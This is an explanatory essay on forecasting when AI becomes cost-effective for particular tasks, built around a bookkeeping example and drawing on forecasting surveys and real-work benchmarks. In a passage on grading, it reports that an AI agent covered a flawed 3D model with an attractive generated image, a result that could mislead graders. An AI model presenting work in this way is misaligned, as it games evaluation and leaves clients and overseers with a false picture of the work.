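# Forecasting when AI becomes useful for particular tasks

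## What does it mean for AI to become useful for a task?

Forecasting the usefulness of artificial intelligence (AI) for a task means predicting when AI systems will do that task well enough, and cheaply enough, that people choose to use them for it. The task might be translating a product manual or checking a company's invoices. Such a forecast is much narrower than predicting when AI will match people at everything, and it differs from predicting total employment or scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems developers use to compare AI models. The subject draws on computer science to measure what AI models can do, and at least as much on labour economics, which has long studied work one task at a time.

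Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm spends 4 hours reconciling a month of supplier invoices. She compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, follows up any difference and enters the result in the accounts. At 40 dollars an hour, the human cost is 160 dollars. The hourly rate is an assumed full cost to her employer, including pay, taxes, benefits and office costs. The median wage for the occupation was 24.36 dollars an hour in 2025, according to O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

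Two well-informed people could answer "last year" and "in the 2030s" when asked when AI will be useful for those 4 hours of work, and not disagree, because they have different events in mind.

### Four events

People who say that AI "can do" a task may mean any of these:

- First success: a model does the task properly once.
- Reliable competence: the model's output usually meets the standard that a client or employer would expect of a competent person.
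- The usefulness threshold: using AI for the task, checking and correction included, costs less than having a person do it to the same standard.
- Adoption: a stated share of the people or firms that do the task regularly use AI for it.

Even a first success at a task is easy to misjudge. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* tests a model on a piece of its author's own work, rebuilding the website for an economic simulation. The model produced a working website that looked good at first, and someone who checked it for two minutes would probably have counted it as a success. But many of its predictions differed vastly from those of the official simulation, and it lacked a feature for comparing settings.

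Infante's *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* distinguishes a model's ceiling, the most complex task it can sometimes do, from its floor, the simplest task it sometimes fails at. He puts the ceilings of current models above those of most people but their floors fairly low, with mistakes one would expect from a young child. A model's first success at a task depends on its ceiling, but reliable competence depends mostly on its floor, because a long task gives the model many chances to fail at something simple.

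Suppose the bookkeeper has 200 invoices a month and a model has a 99% chance of handling each one correctly, independently of the rest. Its chance of a month without errors is 0.99^200, or about 13%. It will produce a perfect month before long if someone keeps trying, but most months will contain an error. At 99.9% accuracy per invoice, the chance of a perfect month rises to about 82%. Real errors are not independent, and bookkeepers make some too, so these figures only illustrate how large the difference between occasional and reliable success can be. Of the clerks who answered O*NET's survey, 81% called being exact or accurate extremely important in their work.

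A system that can do a task can still cost too much to use, because somebody has to connect it to the firm's accounts, adapt it to the firm's unusual cases and check its output. For computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that 80% of tasks were technically feasible to automate, but only 23% of worker tasks, measured by pay, were both feasible and cost-effective.

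AI can also pass the usefulness threshold before it reaches reliable competence, if its errors are quick to spot. A draft with four mistakes is worse than what a competent person would hand over. But if the bookkeeper can find and fix them in an hour, she spends 40 dollars of her time on a task that used to cost 160. The four events therefore usually happen in the order listed, but not necessarily.

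Adoption has its own delays. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a technology as moving from new methods and capabilities to products, then to early adoption, and then to adaptation by the people and organisations that use it. He stresses the large gap between models and products, and argues that tests of a model do not show whether products are useful. Driverless cars took about a decade and a half to get from the first demonstration drives to a working service from Waymo, according to a post on the forum LessWrong that shares its title, *When will AI transform the economy*, with Infante's essay. Invoice software is far less dangerous than a car on a public road, so its delay could be far shorter. The delay could also vary a good deal between firms, and the date of the first demonstration would not show by how much.

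AI's first success at a task, its usefulness for that task and its adoption need separate forecasts because they depend on different factors. Better models bring the first success sooner. AI can also become useful sooner without a better model if wages rise, AI prices fall or someone invents a quicker way to check the output. Adoption depends on contracts, habits, liability and whether the firm's owner knows about the product.

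### Tasks and jobs

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable output, and economists commonly model a job as a bundle of tasks. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) explains that a new technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. It changes the cost, speed or feasibility of particular activities within the job. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard version of the theory, in which a firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. The usefulness threshold is the point at which the machine becomes cheaper than the worker.

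Most research on AI and work takes its list of tasks from O*NET, the Department of Labor's database. The latest release of O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks, each tied to exactly one occupation. A task is "core" if workers rate it both relevant and important enough, and "supplemental" otherwise.

The entry for bookkeeping clerks lists 28 tasks, from preparing payroll to maintaining inventory records. The closest to the invoice example is "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information", and a separate statement covers reporting discrepancies. Neither specifies how many invoices there are, how messy they are or how accurate the result must be. The statements are good for finding tasks, but a forecaster has to narrow them before attaching a date. It also helps to distinguish a task from a single instance of it, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do. Reconciling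 supplier invoices is a task, and reconciling one firm's invoices for August is an instance of it.

We can't infer much about a whole job from the date when AI becomes useful for one of its tasks. If the bookkeeper works full time, 4 hours is between 2% and 3% of her working month. Counting the tasks AI can help with can also mislead, because some tasks take far longer than others. Under a widely used method, AI could speed up 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time.

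### Why exposure scores carry no date

The method behind the 44% produces an exposure score, a rating of how far AI could in principle do or speed up a task. The most influential set comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They looked at large language models, the kind of AI that produces text and that powers ChatGPT, and asked whether such a model could cut the time for a task by at least half at equal quality. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, sorted tasks into three groups:

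- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the output worse.
- E1, direct exposure: the model by itself, through an ordinary chat window, can halve the time.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model by itself cannot halve the time, but someone could build software on top of it that would.

From these labels come three scores for an occupation. The lowest, α, is the share of tasks in E1. The highest, ζ, is E1 plus E2. The middle one, β, equals E1 + 0.5 × E2, because added software takes further investment. Suppose a rater put 7 of the clerk's 28 tasks in E1, 14 in E2 and 7 in E0. Counting all tasks equally, α would be 25%, β 50% and ζ 75%. (The published scores give core tasks double weight.)

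Eloundou and colleagues found that a model alone could significantly speed up about 15% of tasks across the US economy, and that added software would raise this to between 47% and 56%. Most of the higher figure therefore depends on software that someone *could* build. The study labels the tasks that need this software E2, without estimating when anyone will build it, what it will cost or who will buy it. They write in the abstract that they make no prediction about the timeline of development or adoption.

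Later work has mostly confirmed that this omission is serious. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that exposure measures are not linked to wages, prices or investment costs and don't estimate the likelihood of adoption. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the exposure literature cannot predict the pace of automation because it tries to measure overall potential. In survey data from *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), exposure scores explain 7% to 44% of the variation in adoption across tasks, depending on the score.

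Researchers could repeat the rating every year and read a date off the trend, which would help, but the choice of rater makes a large difference. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the same 2023 rubric (the list of rating criteria). Average exposure differed between them by a factor of 3.6. If the rater changes each year along with the technology, nobody can tell how much of a rise comes from better AI and how much from a more generous rater.

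The scores are still useful. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) defends them as a measure of what workers could do with AI, which data on current use will understate wherever organisations are slow to adopt it, but also warns that their validity decays rapidly. Lund and colleagues call the scores signals rather than forecasts. That seems right, since a high score is a good reason to estimate when AI will become useful for a task but does not itself provide a date.

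### Turning an event into a question

A forecasting question asks about the future in words precise enough that two people with the same evidence would later give the same answer. Resolving the question means settling it by a rule fixed in advance. "Will AI do bookkeeping by 2028?" can't be resolved because it doesn't specify which of the four events counts. In the invoice example, each of the four events gets its own question, all with the same closing date.

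| Event | Question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| First success | By 31 December 2027, will an AI system have reconciled one real month of a firm's supplier invoices without human help and without an error? | One documented run that an accountant has checked line by line |
| Reliable competence | By 31 December 2027, will experienced bookkeepers have accepted an AI system's reconciliations in at least 90 of 100 test months, without knowing who or what did the work? | A blind trial that mixes AI and human work from several firms |
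| Usefulness threshold | By 31 December 2027, will the AI fee plus the bookkeeper's time for checking and correction, at 40 dollars an hour, come to less than 160 dollars for a month of the same standard? | Software bills and timesheets from firms in a trial |
| Adoption | By 31 December 2027, will at least half of US firms that reconcile supplier invoices use AI for it in most months? | A survey that the question names in advance |

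A forecaster could answer 97%, 70%, 60% and 10% without contradiction. The cut-offs of 90 months and half of firms are choices, and different ones would give different dates. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that exposure measures assume the work process stays the same, and forecasting questions can have the same flaw. If suppliers switch to electronic invoices that match themselves to orders, for example, the task may vanish before AI takes it over. The question's writer should say beforehand whether that resolves as "no" or cancels the question.

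Forecasts of dates are usually given as medians. One person's median is the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. For a group, the median is the middle answer. If five forecasters give 2027, 2027, 2029, 2032 and 2040, the median is 2029. The average is 2031 because the 2040 answer raises it.

Grace (2017) reported on an early survey that asked machine learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks would be feasible for AI. The median respondent considered either 16 or 28 of the tasks more likely than not to be feasible within ten years, depending on how the survey framed the question. Feasibility also doesn't imply that anyone would pay for the result.

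### Who would use the dates

An employer mostly needs to know when AI will reach the usefulness threshold. If the bookkeeper retires next June, the firm can hire a permanent replacement, or hire a contractor for a year and then reconsider. The contractor looks better if forecasters expect AI to reach the threshold for most of her tasks within that year. A forecast for invoices alone would not be enough to decide, because they take up so little of her month.

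Someone thinking of training as a bookkeeper cares more about adoption a few years from now. O*NET reports that occupations at this level usually require one or two years of training, so a person who starts in January 2027 will be looking for work in 2028 or 2029. If half of firms will be using AI for routine bookkeeping by then, a course with more auditing may be the better choice.

A labour department might have to decide when to open a retraining scheme for the 1.6 million Americans in this occupation. Lund and colleagues argue that policymakers need to know when to activate a given response, but they would rather governments prepare several responses with clear triggers than rely on a forecast that may be wrong. That is a fair objection to basing policy on a single date. Still, a trigger such as "a quarter of firms use AI for this task" has to be defined as carefully as a forecasting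 question, and colleges need time to set up courses. The department can use a forecast of when the trigger will be met to decide when to start preparing.

AI safety researchers could use the dates to plan their work. A team with 50,000 records of a model's behaviour to check for signs of deception might hire readers now, or work on something else for the year and have AI read the records later. Cost matters less to this team than to the bookkeeper's employer, because a missed case could do more damage than any saving on salaries would make up for. The team should wait for reliable competence before using AI, and set the standard for "reliable" well above "usually".

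## Is forecasting of task usefulness neglected, and why?

Published forecasts about AI are plentiful, but few predict when it will become useful for a particular task. Most concern the arrival of general AI, benchmark scores, AI companies' finances, employment, or overall economic growth.

### What people forecast now

The widest range comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes monthly surveys of more than 300 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, along with 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, where many people give probabilities on the same questions and are scored once the answers are known.

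The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AGI here means a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could therefore count as AGI and still cost too much to use for any of those tasks. It seems more likely that AI will be useful for many of them long before it meets the definition, but we can't infer from the AGI date which ones, or when.

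LEAP also covers benchmarks, including the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. LEAP's median expert expects 260 billion dollars of private investment in AI worldwide by 2030, up from 130 billion in 2024. Question writers elsewhere have proposed forecasting what OpenAI and Anthropic will be worth in 2030, and how much of Google's revenue will come from models trained by DeepMind, its AI lab.

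Forecasts about work usually concern jobs. LEAP's median expert expects US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued. The forecasting platform Metaculus has also run a tournament on labour. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth range from 0.1% to 30%.

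LEAP's question about the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI is the closest thing in this list to a usefulness forecast. The median expert predicted 18% for 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. This forecast of adoption has a date and can be checked, but it covers all work at once, so it could come true whether or not any bookkeeper uses AI for invoices.

### The Chicago Fed study

The most thorough study of AI's economic effects by this method is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, FRI and several universities. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

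Participants first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

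Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving 45% to slow and 13% to rapid. Participants then forecast the economy four times, once overall and once assuming each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts overall and under the rapid scenario. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was 62.6% in early 2025.

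| Forecast | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

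Economists expected unemployment of 5% in both 2030 and 2050, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. AI specialists predicted 8% for 2050 in the rapid scenario. Economists expected generative AI to help with 10% of work hours in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid. LEAP's experts predicted 18% for much the same quantity as the economists' 10%. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, economists expected generative AI to help with 62% of work hours, while superforecasters expected 33%.

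Karger and colleagues also asked about support for policies. Economists most often supported retraining, at 72%, and least often a federal job guarantee, at 14%, although 57% of the public supported the guarantee. The retraining proposal would pay to retrain displaced workers in industries at high risk of automation. A government that adopted it would have to work out which workers will be displaced and when.

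The study gives only rough guidance on that. Each participant ranked 10 of 43 occupational groups by how they expected employment to change from 2025 to 2030. Economists expected the strongest growth in personal care, personal services and health, and declines among keyboard clerks, other clerical support workers and machine operators. Bookkeepers were grouped with stock clerks and transport clerks as "numerical and material recording clerks".

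The scenarios come closer to measuring usefulness than the economic questions do, because participants were told to count a capability only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. But each scenario covers many tasks, and participants judged which scenario would fit best overall. Their answers therefore don't show whether they expected, for example, AI to become worth using for paralegal work in 2028 and robots to still be unable to load a dishwasher in 2030.

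Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among economists came from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views about how fast AI will improve. The reason economists gave most often for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. If Karger and colleagues are right about where the uncertainty lies, more forecasts of AI capability won't resolve much of it, but evidence on how quickly people take up AI for particular tasks might, which makes this gap look more important.

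The results call for some caution because only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (about 3%) completed the survey. Only two of the economists came from the group the team had picked for being well known. Weighting the economists by experience and region made little difference to the main results, but it can't correct for other factors that make someone willing to spend eight hours on a survey.

### The exceptions

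Driving passengers is one task with a proper adoption forecast, which has a specific date and a share of trips that somebody already measures. LEAP's median expert predicted that autonomous vehicles will make 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, and the public predicted 12%.

Epoch AI's essay about testing a model on rebuilding a website also gives dated probabilities that AI will be able to do three pieces of its author's work. He counts a task as done when the result is good enough that he would want to use it. He gave AI a 10% chance of building the website properly at the first attempt by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. For writing a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments from colleagues, he gave 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around the turn of 2029. For moving a finished article from Google Docs to two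 websites, which takes him about two hours, he gave 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028.

These are very close to the forecasts this subject needs, though they leave out cost. They are also one person's guesses about his own work, and he will judge for himself whether they were right. He suggests that economists, lawyers and mathematicians also pick three tasks they do regularly, spend a little time getting AI to attempt them, and write down when they expect it to succeed.

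Other forecasts name a task but estimate whether AI could do it, as in the survey of 32 narrow tasks that Grace reported on. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an expert panel from 2020 and 2021 that estimated that 47% of the time people spend washing dishes could be automated within ten years. It is hard to say what would make that estimate true or false.

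Forecasting of task usefulness is neglected only in a fairly narrow sense. People forecast how much AI will be used across the whole economy and what it will be able to do. But outside driving, there are few public forecasts of when AI will be worth using for a specific task, or how many people will use it for that task.

### What happened when a funder asked for more

At least one large funder wanted better evidence on real-world use. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, invited applications for research on what systems built from large language models would do in the world over the next few years. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists the kinds of project it had in mind:

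- randomised trials of how much AI speeds up real work, such as a GitHub study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote a web server in about one hour instead of two
- polls on which tasks people use AI for and how much it helps
- interviews with people who build or deploy AI products
- large collections of case studies from ordinary jobs
- regularly updated figures on revenue, users and investment
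- games in which people guess what a model can do and then find out
- expert forecasts, especially of real-world effects given a certain benchmark result
- overviews that combine all this evidence into a judgment about the near future.

The request closed in May 2024 after leading to $2 million in grants. One grant funded a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. LEAP, which began a year later, is probably that panel. Open Philanthropy also paid for the Chicago Fed study.

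Most of the suggested projects would measure how useful AI is now, which a forecaster needs to know as a starting point. The idea of conditional forecasts could have led to questions like "if AI reaches this benchmark score, what share of bookkeepers will use it for invoices a year later?", but most of the forecasts that followed were much broader. So a shortage of money can't be the only reason task forecasts are rare.

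### Why so few people ask

Benchmark questions are much easier to settle. LEAP's spring survey asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so FRI did not have to measure this itself.

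LEAP has a question about whether progress will be slow, moderate or rapid. No official statistic will show which scenario happened, so FRI asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030. The average answer for rapid was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance. Readers objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Somebody who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will pick "slow" should answer 30%, and so should somebody who thinks that result is only 51% likely. FRI changed the wording. That even specialists made this mistake helps explain why question writers prefer a published score.

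The lack of published data for most tasks is the explanation with the best evidence. It also explains why the rideshare forecast exists, since data on trips already exist. Epoch AI's essay describes this as searching under the streetlight, because people track progress on tidy tasks with clear answers, which suit benchmarks that have to run quickly and automatically.

A second difficulty is that often only people who do a task know what counts as doing it well. The essay's author had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write one of his articles. The first draft had no graphs or links and left out some of the material. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The result looked acceptable, but it had so many small errors that he would rather start from scratch. An outsider who wrote the forecasting question might have accepted it. He also found the article easier to produce than the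 website but expected AI to take longer to manage it, so a general sense of which tasks are hard is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do them.

This probably discourages outsiders from writing questions about bookkeeping, but it doesn't explain why forecasting organisations so rarely ask bookkeepers. LEAP and the Chicago Fed study both recruited people for their knowledge of AI, economics, policy or forecasting, and neither recruited a group for its experience of the tasks AI might take over.

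Firms that try AI on their own work may also keep the results to themselves. A company has little reason to tell competitors that it found a cheap way to process invoices, or to tell anyone that it wasted a year on a failed product. Coefficient Giving wanted interviews because it assumed that AI companies, their customers and investors had a lot of this knowledge. It knew of no project that gathered and analysed case studies on a large scale. Secrecy is a plausible explanation for neglect, but it is hard to test because it leaves little evidence. It also weakens the claim that forecasting is neglected, since some firms may have good forecasts for their own tasks that an inventory of public forecasts would miss.

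Perhaps few people care about any one task. Activity on prediction markets, where people bet on events, is a rough measure of interest. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a play-money market that copies LEAP's question, appears to have 5 traders and a volume of 805 in the site's currency. That is very little, but the question covers the whole US workforce, so we can't infer from it that narrower questions attract even less interest. People may also have stayed away only because they dislike waiting until 2030 for their winnings. And people whose pay depends on a task can care strongly about it even when bettors care little.

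The last explanation is that exposure scores already seem to serve as forecasts of usefulness. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* reviews three ways researchers have predicted automation: analysing the features of tasks, matching tasks to similar AI patents, and asking experts when a task will become automatable. Only in the third do researchers directly ask for a date, but all three are called prediction. Some economists then base forecasts on the scores. Karger and colleagues describe one by Aghion and Bunel, who used the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues to estimate 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Aghion and Bunel had to assume how fast firms will adopt AI and what share of the exposed tasks will be profitable to automate, both of which a usefulness forecast would estimate.

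On the other hand, the economists in the Chicago Fed study don't seem to have confused exposure with a forecast. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between an occupation's exposure score and the share of economists who expected it to grow. Job growth depends on much besides AI, so this is weak evidence. Researchers can also add what exposure scores leave out when they want to. The computer-vision model that Brookings describes includes labour costs, the proficiency a task requires and the firm's decision to adopt. Exposure scores have probably drawn some effort away from forecasts with specific dates, but they seem a smaller obstacle than the lack of data to show whether such forecasts were right.

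### Is AI forecasting worth funding?

Neglected work isn't necessarily valuable, and some critics think forecasting of every kind already gets too much money. The sharpest criticism comes from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has paid for much of this work. Critics there put the movement's spending on forecasting at close to 100 million dollars and ask which decisions it has improved. Donations for malaria nets or campaigns against battery cages save lives or get hens out of cages, while the results forecasters can show are platforms, tournaments and good scores for accuracy. The critics add that forecasting is easy to mistake for useful work because it is fun, and that organisations would be paying for forecasts on the questions they face if forecasting were so useful.

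People who run forecasting organisations reply that their work has influenced important decisions, but that they can't publish many of the details. They also argue that beliefs about AI timelines already shape careers and large budgets, so it makes sense to spend a small fraction of that money on checking those beliefs. The second argument is better, because outsiders can't assess confidential successes and the people reporting them have jobs that depend on forecasting being seen as useful. There is also little public evidence that influential forecasts have led to better decisions.

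Another reply is that forecasters have been answering the wrong questions. In *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*, Wentworth (2022) describes searching Manifold for help with his research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He wanted to know which recent papers would hold up in a year or two, and which lines of research he would wish he had dropped sooner. He found a huge number of markets on when AI would reach various capabilities and almost nothing else. He argues that these dates matter little to what a researcher does from day to day. He advises picturing a person's working day in detail and asking which predictions would change it.

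In the discussion that followed, a member of Manifold's staff agreed that good questions are the bottleneck and added that writing them often takes deep knowledge of the subject. This is the same difficulty as with bookkeeping. It also weakens Wentworth's reply, because working out what matters to a decision may take most of the effort, and once someone has turned the decision into a precise question, the forecast may add little.

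A simple example shows how much a forecast can be worth. Suppose the bookkeeper's employer can hire a contractor for a year for 6,000 dollars more than a permanent replacement, and letting a permanent replacement go after a year would cost 15,000. The contractor is the better choice if the chance that AI takes over most of the job within the year is above 6,000 / 15,000, or 40%. A forecast that moves the employer's estimate from 57% to 53% is worth nothing to her, because she would hire the contractor either way. One that moves it from 20% to 60%, if well founded, saves her 0.6 × 15,000 − 6,000 = 3,000 dollars on average. No firm would pay for a panel of forecasters to save 3,000 dollars. But if 1,000 firms were in her position, the same forecast would be worth 3 million dollars to them together, more than Open Philanthropy granted under its entire request.

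## Can tests on real work show how close AI is?

To estimate when AI will be worth using for invoices, the bookkeeper's employer needs to know how well it handles them now. Several groups have tested AI on work that people normally get paid for, and their results look contradictory. By November 2026, leading models had matched professionals on one test, completed about 40% of the freelance projects on another and passed only 12% of the tasks on a third. Most of the difference probably comes from how much information a model starts with, what counts as success and which tasks each test includes.

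### The tests and their scores

GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025, uses tasks from a wide range of US jobs. A model and a professional both do each task, and other experts compare the two results without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the experts rate the model's work at least as good as the professional's. People usually describe a score of about 50% as parity. Epoch AI's essay about automating its author's job reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached parity by February 2026 and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better.

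OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, beat its predecessor on this test by 6.2 percentage points.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses 240 projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built the index with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team started with 550 projects and kept those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and was worth $200, though a few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and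 $633.

In this test, an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to work through many steps by itself) has to deliver the finished project. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent passed on 6 of the 240 projects in October 2025, a rate of 2.5%.

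The rate has risen quickly since then. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published the GDPx test on 2 November 2026 and hopes it will replace GDPval. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, software, law and finance. According to Under30CEO, a business site, agents normally have up to eight hours for each task, and the score is the average success rate over three attempts. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish article, lists Opus 5.5 first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and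 GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, contains 91 tasks from projects that would take people several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model in June 2026, Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. UC Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence tested agents on real assignments from working professionals, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that they succeeded about one time in four.

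| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A description with every detail it needs | Experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | Parity or better (February 2026) |
| RLI | A client's brief and files | A reasonable client would accept the work | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPx | A simulated workplace, with thousands of files in some tasks | The agent passes the task | 12% (November 2026) |
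| AA-Briefcase | Thousands of messages, transcripts and data files | The work meets every criterion | 3% (June 2026) |

### What the model has to find for itself

SemiAnalysis criticises GDPval for putting everything the model needs into the prompt. In most jobs, finding the relevant information is a large part of the work. In one GDPx finance task, the agent joins a mock deal in which an investment fund buys a majority stake in a snack company. The agent has to search about 2,000 files for the relevant facts, as a junior employee would.

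Both kinds of test could include the invoice task. A GDPval-style version would give the model the month's invoices, orders and delivery records, and the firm's rules for handling differences. A GDPx-style version would instead give it access to the firm's email, shared folders and accounts. The model might have to discover that one supplier changed its name in March, or that the warehouse records late deliveries in a separate spreadsheet. A model could do very well on the first version and fail the second, although most people would describe both as reconciling a month of supplier invoices.

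The errors on AA-Briefcase fit this explanation. The Decoder reports that weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but overlook details that emerge only from combining several sources. Counting these oversights probably understates how bad they are for an employer, because a reviewer would need to read the same sources to notice them.

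RLI is difficult for a different reason. The agent gets the brief and the input files, but it often needs to use professional software for drawing, modelling or editing video, and agents are still bad at operating visual programs. Bookkeeping involves mostly text and numbers, so a bookkeeper's employer can't learn much from an agent's failure to design a convincing ring. RLI also leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, so the automation rate doesn't measure how an agent would handle a vague request or a client who changes her mind.

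Scores also depend on elicitation, the work put into prompts, tools and set-up to get a model's best performance. For the July results, the RLI team gave each agent a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. The previous leader, Opus 4.6, had scored 4.17% in a different set-up, Claude Cowork. Some of the rise to 16.1% may therefore come from better tools and the review step rather than a better model.

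The rise is still real for an employer, who can buy the better tools too. But the better tools make it harder to tell from the score how fast the models themselves are improving.

### Who grades the work

Experts often disagree about the quality of a piece of work. When human experts compared a model's work with a professional's on a selected set of GDPval tasks, they agreed with each other only 71% of the time, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. One expert's verdict on one task is therefore weak evidence, though the average over many comparisons can still be informative.

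AI judges would be much cheaper than human ones, and the RLI team tried them. According to The Decoder, the AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as human evaluators did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as high. They still ranked the models in the right order. AI judges may therefore be good enough to pick the better of two models, but not to decide whether a client would accept the work of either.

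In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the building while its 3D model was still flawed. To notice the flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect its geometry. An AI judge has the same trouble with visual software as the agent it is grading.

This is a reason to be careful with the newest RLI result, 41.3%, which Hinchcliffe takes from comparisons that Anthropic published about its own model. If the Center for AI Safety's evaluators graded those projects by the same standard as in July, the best score more than doubled in about four months. If an AI judge did any of the grading, the true rate could be much lower.

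The tasks can also be faulty, so a model may fail one without making a mistake. SemiAnalysis ran its quality checks on another popular benchmark, which tests coding, and flagged nearly half of the tasks as broken.

### What counts as success

A model can reach parity with professionals on GDPval and still sometimes produce work that a client couldn't use. Suppose experts prefer a model's work in 60 of 100 comparisons. In each of the other 40, the model might have written a slightly duller report than the professional's, or invented a figure that would make the client lose a lawsuit. Either counts as one loss. Some tests penalise serious errors more. On Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, a submission with an invented citation scores zero on the main measure.

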